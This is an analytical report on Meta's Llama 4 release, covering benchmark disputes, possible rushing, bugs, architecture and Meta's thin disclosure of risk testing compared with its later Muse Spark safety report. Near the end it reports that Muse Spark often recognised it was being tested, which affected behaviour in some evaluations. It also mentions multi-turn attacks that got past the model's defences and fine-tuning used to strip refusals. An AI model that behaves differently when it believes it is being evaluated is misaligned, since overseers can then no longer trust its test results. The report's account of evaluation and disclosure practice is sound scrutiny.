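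Meta did run one test that required more understanding. In MTOB, a model reads a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, and then translates between Kalamang and English. A model is very unlikely to have learned Kalamang from the web, so it has to learn from the book. The scores come from Meta's internal runs and measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

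| Model and direction | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|
| Scout, into Kalamang | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Scout, into English | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| Maverick, into Kalamang | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Maverick, into English | 46.4 | 46.7 |

Neither model improved noticeably when given the second half of the book, and both got slightly worse at translating into Kalamang. The second half may contain little that helps, but there is no evidence in these figures that the models benefited from more text. Maverick also beat Scout throughout, although its advertised context window is a tenth as long. The whole book fills only a very small part of Scout's advertised window of 10 million tokens.

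The independent results were worse. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models understand long narratives. Models must follow changes over time, predict what will happen next, and separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. The Decoder reports that at 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick was no better than the older Llama 3.3 70B.

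Andriy Burkov, who writes books on machine learning, called the 10-million-token window "virtual" in a post that VentureBeat quoted. He argued that Scout would mostly give poor output beyond 256,000 tokens because Meta had not trained it on anything longer. He may well be right, but that can't explain why Scout did badly on Fiction.live's test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, less than half the length it was trained on. Broken implementations might explain part of that result, but probably not all of Gemini's 75-point lead.

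Few outsiders could have tested the full 10-million-token window, because the text has to fit in memory along with the model. FastML therefore expected hosting companies not to offer anything close to that length. Meta had grounds to say that Scout could accept an input this long and find a sentence in it, but it had published no evidence that Scout could reason over such an input.

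## Was the release rushed, and is that why the models disappointed?

Meta probably hurried the launch, but nobody has documented that it hurried the training. It published the models on a Saturday with some of Scout's settings missing from the files, and some hosting partners took days or weeks to offer the models. Bugs made Llama 4 look worse than it was, but they can't account for most of the disappointment, because the fixes with measured effects changed scores by only a few points. Behemoth, the one Llama 4 model Meta held back, reportedly still fell short after months of extra time.

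### Signs of haste

| Sign | Standing | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice after missing technical targets | Reported from two unnamed people | Meta was waiting for a better model |
| Meta released the models on a Saturday | Documented | They were ready that day |
| Meta moved the release forward from Monday 7 April | Inferred from a change in its code | The date was a placeholder |
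| Meta wanted the models out before LlamaCon on 29 April | Event documented, motive inferred | Meta still had more than three weeks |
| Partners received the models late | Inferred from when they offered them | Partners ran their own tests first |
| Meta "dropped the models as soon as they were ready" | Documented, in Al-Dahle's words | "Ready" meant finished |
| Scout's files lacked settings it needed | Documented in Meta's code | An ordinary slip |

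On Friday 4 April, the day before the release, the subscription news site The Information reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 at least twice and might do so again. Its two sources said the model had done worse on technical benchmarks than Meta had hoped, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Meta also worried that the model was less capable than OpenAI's at humanlike voice conversation. The sources expected a release later in April, so either the plan changed quickly or they hadn't heard the latest plan.

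Lambert, writing in Interconnects, called a Saturday launch "utterly bizarre" for one of a major company's most prominent products. Most people had expected Llama 4 at LlamaCon, Meta's developer conference. Lambert also found a change in Meta's public code that pointed to Monday 7 April as the original date. Zuckerberg explained the timing by saying "that's when it was ready". Mowshowitz, who quoted this in *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, did not accept the explanation. It is a weak one, because it doesn't explain why Meta didn't wait until Monday.

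Releasing the models two days early would have made almost no difference to their quality, since they took months to train, but it could have mattered a lot to a hosting company preparing for a Monday launch.

The bigger puzzle is why Meta didn't wait the 24 days until LlamaCon. It may have been satisfied with the models, and it may also have feared that rivals would overtake it. DeepSeek was already ahead among open-weight developers, and Alibaba was about to release its next model family, Qwen 3. Lambert asked whether Meta had panicked and seen this as its only chance to reach the state of the art.

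The evidence from partners is mixed. Meta announced that partners would offer the models "in the coming days". GitHub (2025) announced general availability in its catalogue on 14 April, and Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E* gives 29 April as the release date of its hosted version. According to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*, the early hosts Groq and Fireworks accepted only 128,000 tokens of input and Together.ai 328,000, far below the 10 million Meta had advertised. But a host might set such a limit to save memory, and the dates don't show when Meta handed over the weights. At least one group had the weights early. Red Hat's *Llama 4 herd is here with Day 0 inference support in vLLM* (2025) credits "close collaboration with Meta" for making vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, work with Llama 4 on launch day.

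Meta's own code is better evidence. Scout needs two numbers to interpret word positions correctly, and the settings file that shipped with the model did not contain them. An engineer added them to Meta's software and wrote in a comment, preserved in *Mirror llama4 rope scaling fixes, small model simplify*, that they should "ideally" have come from that file but that "we have shipped the models everywhere". Bharambe (2025) logged the change in *Commit graph* on 9 April, a few hours after a fix to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Another week of checking tends to catch this kind of mistake, though engineers also make such mistakes without a deadline.

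### Evidence that Meta took its time

Repeated delays can also mean that a company is waiting for quality. If Meta postponed Llama 4 twice because it was weak at reasoning, it twice put the model ahead of the schedule. Lambert's list of Llama releases shows the gaps between major versions growing, from under five months between the first and second Llama to nine months before Llama 3 and nearly twelve before Llama 4. He complained that Meta had taken so long to ship that the bar had become impossible to clear.

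Meta could have delayed the release twice, then lost patience and released the models before they were ready. Proving that would require evidence that they were still missing Meta's targets on 5 April. The Information's sources described poor results during development but did not say whether Meta had fixed the problem before the release.

The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, which relays more of The Information's reporting, supports a more specific case for a compressed schedule. Meta had reportedly argued internally for over a year about whether to adopt the mixture-of-experts design. A key turning point came when DeepSeek got strong results from it with limited resources, and Meta set up "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods. If those results were from DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, Meta had little more than three months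 to build its first mixture-of-experts models.

Meta's published figures give a rough idea of whether that was possible. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For Behemoth, 288 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens give about $5.2\times10^{25}$ operations. Meta said that it trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed the run would take about 48 days without interruptions, which would leave roughly seven weeks for failed attempts, post-training and testing. That would be a tight schedule, though not an impossible one.

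But the starting date is doubtful. Maverick's knowledge cutoff is August 2024, which suggests that Meta had gathered much of its training data well before V3 appeared. DeepSeek had also released earlier mixture-of-experts models, any of which could have been the turning point. The tight schedule is therefore a guess based on a secondhand account of unnamed sources.

### What the "lightweight" training stages were

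If Meta did take a shortcut, post-training is a natural place to look, because it comes last. In a column after the launch, The Information wrote that it was beginning to look as though Meta "may have rushed the release". Meta itself had described two of Maverick's three post-training stages as "lightweight". Its full recipe was:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Meta had older Llama models grade the examples and discarded more than half as too easy.
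2. Online reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Meta kept pausing to test the prompts on the latest version of the model, and retained only those of medium or high difficulty.
3. Direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta used this for leftover problems with the quality of responses.

Llama 3 had gone through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, according to Cameron Wolfe's *The Challenges of Creating a Frontier-Level LLM*, a technical explanation of Llama 4. Meta said it had learned that too much of either can "over-constrain" a model. Reinforcement learning can only reward approaches that the model tries, and a model trained heavily on worked examples tries fewer of them. DeepSeek had gone further with R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model that skipped supervised fine-tuning.

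There is a similar reason for dropping easy prompts. Suppose the model attempts a prompt eight times and the training method compares each attempt with the average of the eight, as many methods do. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

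In reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, a prompt is useful only if some answers are right and others are wrong. With eight answers, the chance of such a mix is 99% for a prompt the model gets right half the time, but only 34% for one it gets right 95% of the time. Most of the computation spent on the easier prompt would be wasted. Meta said it filtered out such uninformative prompts when it trained Behemoth.

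"Lightweight" refers to a choice about data, and Meta had a reasonable technical basis for it. Meta made Behemoth's supervised stage even lighter, discarding 95% of the examples, even though it was not rushing to release that model on 5 April. Meta has not said how long Maverick's reinforcement learning ran or whether the model was still improving when that stage ended. Meta may have stopped it early, but no published account documents a shortened schedule for this or any other stage.

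### How much the bugs mattered

Al-Dahle blamed unfinished implementations for the uneven quality people were seeing. He was at least partly right. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, describes three errors that developers corrected after the launch.

The most important bug affected attention, the process by which the model weighs earlier words. Llama 4 does this in many parallel "heads", and the software is supposed to rescale the numbers in each head separately, but some programs rescaled them all together. Fixing this raised a Llama 4 model's score on MMLU Pro, a test of expert knowledge, from 68.58% to 71.53%. Unsloth doesn't name the model, but it was probably Scout, because both scores are far below Maverick's 80.5%.

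In another error, some software set the tiny constant that prevents division by zero to a tenth of its correct value. This changes almost nothing for numbers of ordinary size. The last error was the pair of settings missing from Scout's files. Without them, Meta's code used older values that made the slowest of Scout's position signals turn twice as fast as they should. Unsloth gives no before-and-after score for either fix.

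A three-point gain is useful, but it wouldn't make a disappointing model impressive. Scout's larger jump on Artificial Analysis's index came from the change in grading that The Decoder reported, not from a bug fix. Unsloth also claims that its corrected versions were much more accurate than several hosting companies' services. It has an interest in promoting those versions, but if the claim is right, some early users were judging a faulty version of the model.

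Well-made software could closely reproduce Meta's results on two tests. In an undated announcement, the vLLM project reports that the released Maverick scored 80.4% on MMLU Pro and 89.4% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts. Meta's figures were 80.5% and 90%. It is therefore unlikely that a hidden fault made the published weights much worse than the model Meta had tested.

Some failures also persisted whatever software people used. VentureBeat described a Reddit user's demonstration of Llama 4 doing badly at programming a simulation of balls bouncing inside a heptagon. In its guide to running Llama 4, Unsloth reports that even the uncompressed model could not properly complete this task or write a copy of the game Flappy Bird. The company tried many hosting services, other people's compressed versions and the standard Hugging Face software. It found that running the model several times and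 asking it to repair its own code resolved most of the problems. That may be acceptable to a programmer, but people expect better from a model advertised as a rival to GPT-4o.

### Architecture, data and computing power

Wolfe attributes the weak debut to Meta changing too much at once. Meta had avoided the mixture-of-experts design for Llama 3 because a conventional network is more stable to train. For Llama 4 it adopted that design and also trained on text, images and video together from the start, used lower-precision arithmetic, lengthened the context window and rebuilt post-training. Other developers had made each of these changes work, but making them all in one generation creates more chances for problems and makes their causes harder to find.

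Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) diagnose Behemoth's problems in more detail in *Meta Superintelligence*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. They believe the causes were a form of attention that divides text into chunks, a change in how the model assigned tokens to experts, poor data, and weak coordination. They don't name their sources for this.

The chunks are the easiest part to check, because Scout and Maverick have them too. In three out of four layers, a token has access only to earlier text in its own chunk, which is 8,192 tokens long. In those layers, the first token of a new chunk can't use even the word immediately before it. This saves a lot of computation, since on a text of 262,144 tokens, a chunked layer makes about a 32nd as many comparisons as an ordinary one. But information from earlier chunks can get through only in the remaining quarter of the layers, where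 a token has access to all the text before it.

This could help explain the poor results on long stories, since a story of 120,000 tokens spans about 15 chunks. It doesn't explain weak answers to short coding prompts, which fit in one chunk. Patel and colleagues were mainly concerned with reasoning models, whose working can run past the end of a chunk. They suspect that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem in time.

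The second part of their diagnosis concerns routing. Most mixture-of-experts models send each token to the experts that suit it best, so popular experts can get too many tokens while others get too little training. Meta reportedly began training Behemoth with the opposite arrangement, which gives each expert the tokens that suit it best. With 16 experts and a batch of 128,000 tokens, for example, each expert might get 8,000. This keeps every expert equally busy in training, but it works badly when the model writes an answer, because the model then processes only one new token per conversation at a time and the later ones don't exist yet. Meta therefore switched to the usual arrangement partway through training, and Patel and colleagues say the result was meaningfully worse than if it had used that arrangement throughout.

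They say Meta also switched its data source during the training run, from public collections to its own web crawler, and struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. Scout and Maverick avoided some of these problems because they learned from Behemoth's outputs and did not inherit its whole design. But a student model can still pick up weaknesses from its teacher model, and Meta had credited Behemoth with making the smaller models the company's best yet.

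A simpler explanation comes from a commenter on *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, who argues that Maverick performed about as well as anyone should have expected from the computation Meta spent on it. The estimate $6ND$ gives these figures:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | $2.2\times10^{24}$ |
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | $4.1\times10^{24}$ |
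| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion | $5.2\times10^{25}$ |

The commenter estimates that GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took around $3\times10^{26}$ operations to train, more than a hundred times Maverick's total, and that DeepSeek's V3 took about twice Maverick's. The comparison with the three closed models is rough because their developers don't publish these numbers. It also leaves out the computation Meta spent on Behemoth, whose outputs were used to train Maverick. Computation can't fully explain the models' disappointing performance, because Scout received nearly twice as much as Maverick and is the weaker model.

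Still, this explanation fits the independent scores well. Maverick roughly matched V3, a larger model that had more training, which is a decent result for a cheap model. Maverick looked like a failure partly because Meta had presented it as the second-best chatbot in the world.

### Disruption inside Meta

Several writers attribute the technical mistakes to how Meta managed its AI work. Patel and colleagues describe competing research directions with no leader to choose between them, and design changes that were added to the model without proper ablations (experiments that test one change at a time). The long argument over mixture-of-experts is consistent with their account, as is The Decoder's report that Meta revised its project management during development. Lambert wrote that the group behind Llama had always shown signs of cultural problems.

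This is plausible, but it is the hardest explanation to test. Most of the detail comes from unnamed people or from outsiders' judgement, and much of it appeared after Llama 4 had disappointed, when people had a reason to find fault. The same organisation had produced Llama 3.1, which was a success. Disruption may have hurt the models by delaying decisions. A team that argues for a year about its architecture has less time to test the one it picks, even if nobody shortens the official schedule.

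### What happened to Behemoth

Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April, calling it one of the smartest language models in the world. The company said the unfinished model outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Interconnects noted that this model outclassed Behemoth.

Early in development, Meta planned to release Behemoth at LlamaCon, according to *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025), a Wall Street Journal story based on people familiar with the matter. The company then moved its internal target to June, and by mid-May to "fall or later", according to *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025). Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and some staff doubted that it improved enough on earlier versions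 to justify a release. Senior executives reportedly blamed the team that had built Llama 4. Meta did not comment and had never publicly committed to a date.

By July, Meta had finished training Behemoth but was holding it back because of underwhelming internal results, according to a New York Times report summarised in TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up its new superintelligence lab. Two people told the Times that Alexandr Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model, according to OODA Loop's *Meta's New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would keep releasing leading open models and had never released everything it developed.

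If haste had been the main problem with Llama 4, Behemoth should have benefited from the extra months. By these accounts, it finished training and still disappointed the people who had built it. That favours the technical explanations, although Meta might have rushed some design choices that later training would not easily undo. The delay also means Meta was willing to hold back a model it considered too weak, which makes it a little less likely that the company knowingly released Scout and Maverick before they were ready.

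Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood, in notes on a personal website, writes that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly, but cites the Times story, which reported only a discussion about doing so. The new lab's first public model was Muse Spark, a closed-weights model that SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* dates to April 2026.

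## Did launch pressure also cut risk testing and disclosure?

There is no reliable evidence that Meta shortened its risk testing to release Llama 4 sooner. The evidence that it disclosed little about that testing is much clearer. At launch, Meta described several kinds of hazard test but published almost no results from them, and it appears never to have published the rest. Lack of time could explain why Meta disclosed so little on 5 April 2025, but it does not easily explain why so little was available more than a year later.

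The leaderboard dispute doesn't settle whether launch pressure also cut risk testing and disclosure, because a company can oversell a chatbot and still check carefully whether it helps people build weapons.

### What Meta published about risk

Meta described its safety work in both the launch announcement and the model card, a document that developers publish with a model to describe its training, uses and limits. In the announcement, Meta said it had filtered the training data and included safety examples in post-training. It also described red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Human experts did some of this, and an automated system called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Testing) did more by holding long conversations with the model in the role of a moderately skilled attacker. Meta said GOAT covered the known risks, which freed the human testers to look for new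 ones.

The model card, in which Meta (2025) covered the most severe hazards, has more detail on methods. Taken together, the two documents contain the following:

| Area | What Meta said it did | What it published about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help an attacker, plus red-teaming | Nothing |
| Child safety | Data filtering, expert assessment and red-teaming, with tests extended to multiple images and languages | Nothing |
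| Cyberattacks | Threat modelling, then hacking challenges for Llama 4 and comparable models | A one-sentence conclusion, without figures |
| Everyday misuse | Adversarial test sets for common applications such as chatbots | Nothing |
| Political refusals and bias | Tests on debated political and social topics | Refusals down from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%, and unequal refusals below 1% |

Meta concluded that Llama 4 did not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Even this conclusion is missing from the version of the model card in Microsoft's model catalogue, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, so a developer who relied on that page would find no conclusion about any severe hazard. Meta was more precise in its card about the emissions from training, which it put at 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide.

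Figures matter here because "we tested it" can mean very different amounts of testing. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that $n$ independent attempts reveal the problem at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works once in a thousand tries, testers have a 63% chance of seeing it succeed in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. After 30,000 failures, the plausible limit falls to 0.01%. These figures understate the risk from real attackers, who change their approach when it fails. Meta gave neither the number of attempts nor the number of successes, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases applies to Llama 4.

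### What Meta's own framework required

Two months before the launch, Meta adopted a *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), which set out how it would decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The framework followed from voluntary commitments Meta had signed in May 2024. It covers only catastrophic cyber, chemical and biological risks, so most testing for child safety and everyday misuse falls outside it.

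Meta starts from threat scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help, or one that enables a small group with modest skills to carry out complex biological work. It then tests for the capabilities each scenario would need. If the model has them, Meta investigates whether it could actually enable the scenario, and assigns it one of three levels:

- Moderate: the model gives no significant "uplift", meaning help beyond what people can already get from textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Meta may release it.
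- High: the model gives significant uplift but does not enable a whole scenario. Meta will not release it until safeguards bring the risk down.
- Critical: the model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't sufficiently reduce the risk. Meta stops development.

The framework has no fixed set of tests or numerical cut-offs, because Meta considered the science of evaluation too immature. Experts weigh the evidence and a leadership team decides. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, calls the commitments very high-level and the cyber threshold very high. A high threshold makes the model card less reassuring, because a model could be quite useful to an ordinary criminal and still fall far short of automating an attack on a well-defended company.

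Meta's framework was also vague about what the company would publish. Meta planned to keep sharing "relevant information" through model cards and research papers, but it did not promise to reveal a model's risk level or test scores. It could therefore have followed the framework for Llama 4 and still published no more than it did.

The framework may not even have applied. Its opening section covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while its glossary defines frontier AI as models that exceed them. The released Maverick roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 and was well behind the leaders, so Meta could argue that it was outside the scope. Making that argument in public would have been awkward, because Meta was advertising a version of Maverick in second place on Chatbot Arena that same week. The cyber section of the model card uses the framework's language of catastrophic outcomes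 and threat scenarios, which suggests that Meta applied at least part of the process.

Readers had particular reason to want the chemical and biological results because the framework lists graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry as an enabling capability, and Maverick had done fairly well on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Answering multiple-choice questions is a long way from producing a weapon, and the framework requires other capabilities too. But Meta's capability results did not obviously rule out the hazard, so assessing it depended heavily on the tests Meta kept private.

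### The missing technical report

Meta had disclosed more about the previous generation. Its 2024 Llama 3 paper reported studies of whether access to the model gave people an advantage in planning cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The framework directed readers to "our Llama research papers" for details of the safeguards on earlier models.

Llama 4 seems to have no equivalent. The OSAI Index, which grades how open AI models are, found no preprint, only a general introduction on Meta's website. In August 2026, Meta's Llama 4 product page offered benchmark scores, downloads and safety tools, but still no technical report or framework assessment. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a paper that appeared in January 2026, has a title much like that of the Llama 3 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, but it describes itself as an independent synthesis of public material and "not an official Meta publication".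 The anonymous post on 1point3acres had mentioned a technical report, so its writer, if genuine, expected there to be one.

### How Stanford scored the disclosure

Stanford CRFM assessed Meta's disclosures about Llama 4 for its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers get one point for each adequate answer to the index's yes-or-no questions about what they have made public.

| What the index asks | Meta's score |
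|---|---|
| Did the developer test capabilities before release and publish the results with the model? | 1 |
| Did it disclose which risks it considered? | 1 |
| Did it test those risks before release and publish the results with the model? | 0 |
| Did it publish the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the risk tests? | 0 |
| Did it disclose which outside bodies evaluated the model before release? | 0 |
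| Did it disclose the parties it contracted to evaluate risks? | 0 |
| Did it list the safety measures it applied in post-training? | 0 |
| Did it publish risk results from before and after those measures? | 0 |
| Did it disclose the risk thresholds that would affect a release? | 1 |

The most telling contrast is between the first and third rows, whose questions are almost the same except that one is about what the model can do and the other is about the harm it might cause. Meta met the standard for capabilities with a table of benchmark scores. For risks, Stanford CRFM found a description of how Meta assesses them but no results.

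The two zeros for outside evaluators are hard to excuse, because a developer can earn either point by stating that it used none. Outside evaluators may still have tested Llama 4, since the model card mentions working with "subject-matter experts", but Meta didn't name them or describe the terms.

The standard is strict in places. Meta's announcement mentioned "the right level of safety data at each stage" of post-training, which Stanford CRFM considered too vague to count as a list of safety measures. Stanford CRFM also didn't count Llama Guard, Meta's filter for prompts and answers, as one of these measures because it is a separate model. Meta got credit elsewhere for recommending such tools to developers and for running a bug bounty. The scores alone don't show whether Meta was more secretive than its rivals, because they measure it against a fixed standard.

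### Too little time, or a choice to publish less?

A rushed company might release a model first and publish the safety results once its staff catch up. Given the other signs of haste, this is quite plausible for the first few weeks after Llama 4's launch, but less plausible for each further month without a report. Tests that Meta had finished by 5 April would not have taken another year to write up.

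Meta also measured political bias. It reported in its announcement that Llama 4 refused fewer political questions than Llama 3.3 and showed a strong political lean half as often, at a rate comparable to that of xAI's Grok. In the model card, Meta stressed that it had worked to reduce needless refusals and "preachy" language. The figures Meta published are on these topics, which were selling points in 2025. This looks more like a choice about what to publicise than a general shortage of time, although a separate team may have produced the political results.

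Meta's February framework, written before the final rush, already left the company free to keep its results private, which also suggests that launch pressure doesn't explain the lack of disclosure. The framework gave a security reason for withholding some details of threat scenarios. That is reasonable for instructions someone could use to cause harm, but it wouldn't prevent Meta from publishing an overall risk level.

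The Llama 3 paper is the main problem for this explanation, because it shows that Meta did not routinely withhold information about its models. The policy may have changed between the two generations. Meta may also have started a report that nobody wanted to finish after Llama 4 disappointed and the company reorganised its AI work around a new lab. This explanation involves neither a policy nor a lack of time, and it fits the known facts about as well.

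Meta's later disclosures show how much more it was able to publish. On 8 April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, Meta promised reports with its risk assessments, test results and reasons for releasing a model. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the new lab's first public model, is dated 28 April.

| | Llama 4, April 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 |
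|---|---|---|
| Risk level | Not published | "High" for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after |
| Chemical and biological tests | No results | Scores on 13 tests, plus refusal rates of 98.0% and 99.4% on two sets of dangerous requests |
| Cyber tests | One-sentence conclusion | Several scores, including 65.4% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges |
| Outside testers | None named | Apollo Research, among others |
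| Child safety and other content rules | No results | Still no figures |

The Muse Spark report includes some unfavourable results. Attackers who adapted their approach over several turns got past the model's defences 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had examined before, which could make good behaviour in tests misleading. Meta followed up and found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

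Another outside firm, Irregular, tested Muse Spark's hacking skills. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes this as a new collaboration, which suggests that the firm had not tested Llama 4 for Meta. Meta has kept up the practice with its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* and its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, a narrower document on a version that reasons for longer.

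This comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of time from that of policy, because Muse Spark came from a different lab, Meta kept its weights closed, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* had replaced the 2025 rules and added a section on loss of control. Still, if the Muse Spark report came out 20 days after Meta promised it, a comparable report on Llama 4 could easily have missed the launch through lack of time. It would then have appeared in late April or May 2025. A decision not to publish, or not to bother, better explains the long silence that followed.

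### What is unknown about the testing schedule

None of this shows whether Meta tested Llama 4 less than it should have. To show that launch pressure cut testing, we would need to know when the safety testers received the final models, how long they had planned to test them, and how long they actually got. It would also help to know whether anyone asked for a delay and what the leadership team saw before it approved the release. Meta hasn't published any of these details. It also scored zero on the questions in Stanford CRFM's index about how long development took and what stages the release went through.

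The reported delays are weak evidence about whether launch pressure cut risk testing. The Information's sources said Meta had postponed Llama 4 because of weak technical results, and did not mention safety. A postponement might have given the red team extra weeks. But if Meta used those weeks to change the model, the testers would have had to repeat some work on the new version, possibly with less time than before.

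Readers also can't tell exactly which versions Meta tested. The model card gives the numerical precision Meta used in its tests, but no dates or version names for the risk evaluations. This matters because safety results for one of the two Mavericks might not hold for the other.

*Meta Pushed Llama 4 Out the Door Over Safety Team Objections* (2026), on the website Intelligibberish, reports that internal documents show safety researchers asking for a delay and being overruled. It credits the documents to the news site Futurism but doesn't name an article, a researcher or a document, and the supposed Futurism story remains untraced. The claim would be important if true, but as it stands it should not count as evidence.

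### Why testing matters more for open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a hazard it discovers after launch by retraining the model, tightening the filters, closing the accounts of people who misuse it, or switching it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't do any of this to their copies. It can publish a safer version, but someone who wants the dangerous behaviour will keep the old one. The developer's own tests can therefore prevent misuse only if it runs them before deciding to release the weights.

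Open-weight models also need harder tests, because someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The developer therefore needs to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. For Muse Spark, Meta tested a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, to get an upper estimate of its capabilities. The Llama 4 model card doesn't mention such a version.

Filters have the same weakness. Meta's tests of common applications measured Llama together with Llama Guard 3, but nobody who downloads Llama 4 has to run the filter. The image version of Llama Guard 3 also could not check a prompt with several images, which Llama 4 accepts. Stanford CRFM's entry quotes Meta describing a successor, Llama Guard 4, that can. This is a small sign that the safeguards were behind the models, though it is hard to finish a filter for a model before the model exists.

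Meta argued in the framework that openness improves safety because outside researchers can examine a model. Researchers did learn a great deal about Llama 4 in its first week, but if they find a hazard after a model's release, it is too late to stop copies from spreading.

A better defence is that Llama 4 probably added little danger. DeepSeek's V3 was already available to download, so an attacker who wanted a model of Maverick's quality had one. This matters under the framework, which covers only outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools. Meta may well have been right to release the models, but general benchmarks are only a rough guide to specific hazards, and the tests that would confirm its judgement have no published results.

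This defence gets weaker as models improve. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, and released it only with added safeguards. Some of those safeguards, such as watching for persistent misuse and reviewing users' activity over time, work only on a service that Meta controls. Meta also did not test for malicious fine-tuning, because users could not get the weights.

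In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). It also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026). Meta had said in April that its new standards apply to both open and closed models, and had promised additional reports for versions with a different risk profile. Such a report on a downloadable Muse Spark would need to include the fine-tuning tests that the first report left out.

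## Have new rules and the cost to Meta changed the incentives?

The incentives have only partly changed. A developer that submits one model to the leaderboard and releases another now runs a clearer risk of losing its place, but it can still test many private variants and leave most of their scores unpublished. Arena, formerly LMArena, has fully adopted just one of the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended. The people who built Llama 4 at Meta faced serious consequences, though probably more because the models were weak than because the score was misleading.

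### What the leaderboard's operator changed

The table compares the recommendations of Singh and colleagues with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Arena shows a private variant's score only to its developer, who can also withdraw the variant early | Refused |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Any developer may test multiple variants, as far as the site has room | Refused |
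| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model that is no longer public, has a newer version, or is worse and dearer than several rivals | Refused |
| Show the models whose ranking is most uncertain | Public models usually get equal exposure, with more for new and leading ones | Partly adopted |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Adopted |

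The public list fixes a problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing in battles, while the site listed only 47 as retired. But the list has little to do with Llama 4, because it doesn't affect what a developer gains from private testing.

Arena's rule on exposure is a compromise that shows both new models and leading models more often. The researchers wanted roughly the first part, since new models have the least certain scores. They did not want extra exposure for the leaders, which LMArena defended in 2025 by saying that visitors want to try the best models. The developer of a leading model therefore still gets more prompts to learn from.

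The argument over open models was partly a misunderstanding. LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of putting open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights. The researchers estimated that closed models received 61.4% of the data, which leaves 38.6% for open models of every kind, close to LMArena's figure. The two sides still disagree about the researchers' suggestion to retire the bottom 30% of each group, which could remove a closed model that ranked above open models still on the site.

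The first two recommendations matter most for Llama 4, and Arena refused both. It made one concession by stating in its policy that every developer may test several variants, so small labs no longer have to ask to find this out, though large companies will still have more variants to test.

LMArena also changed how it labels new scores. In spring 2025 it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the "preliminary" tag introduced on 18 September 2025 covers any model that was tested anonymously before its release. The new rule applies to more models, but it is vaguer about how long the tag stays, because it requires only "enough" fresh votes.

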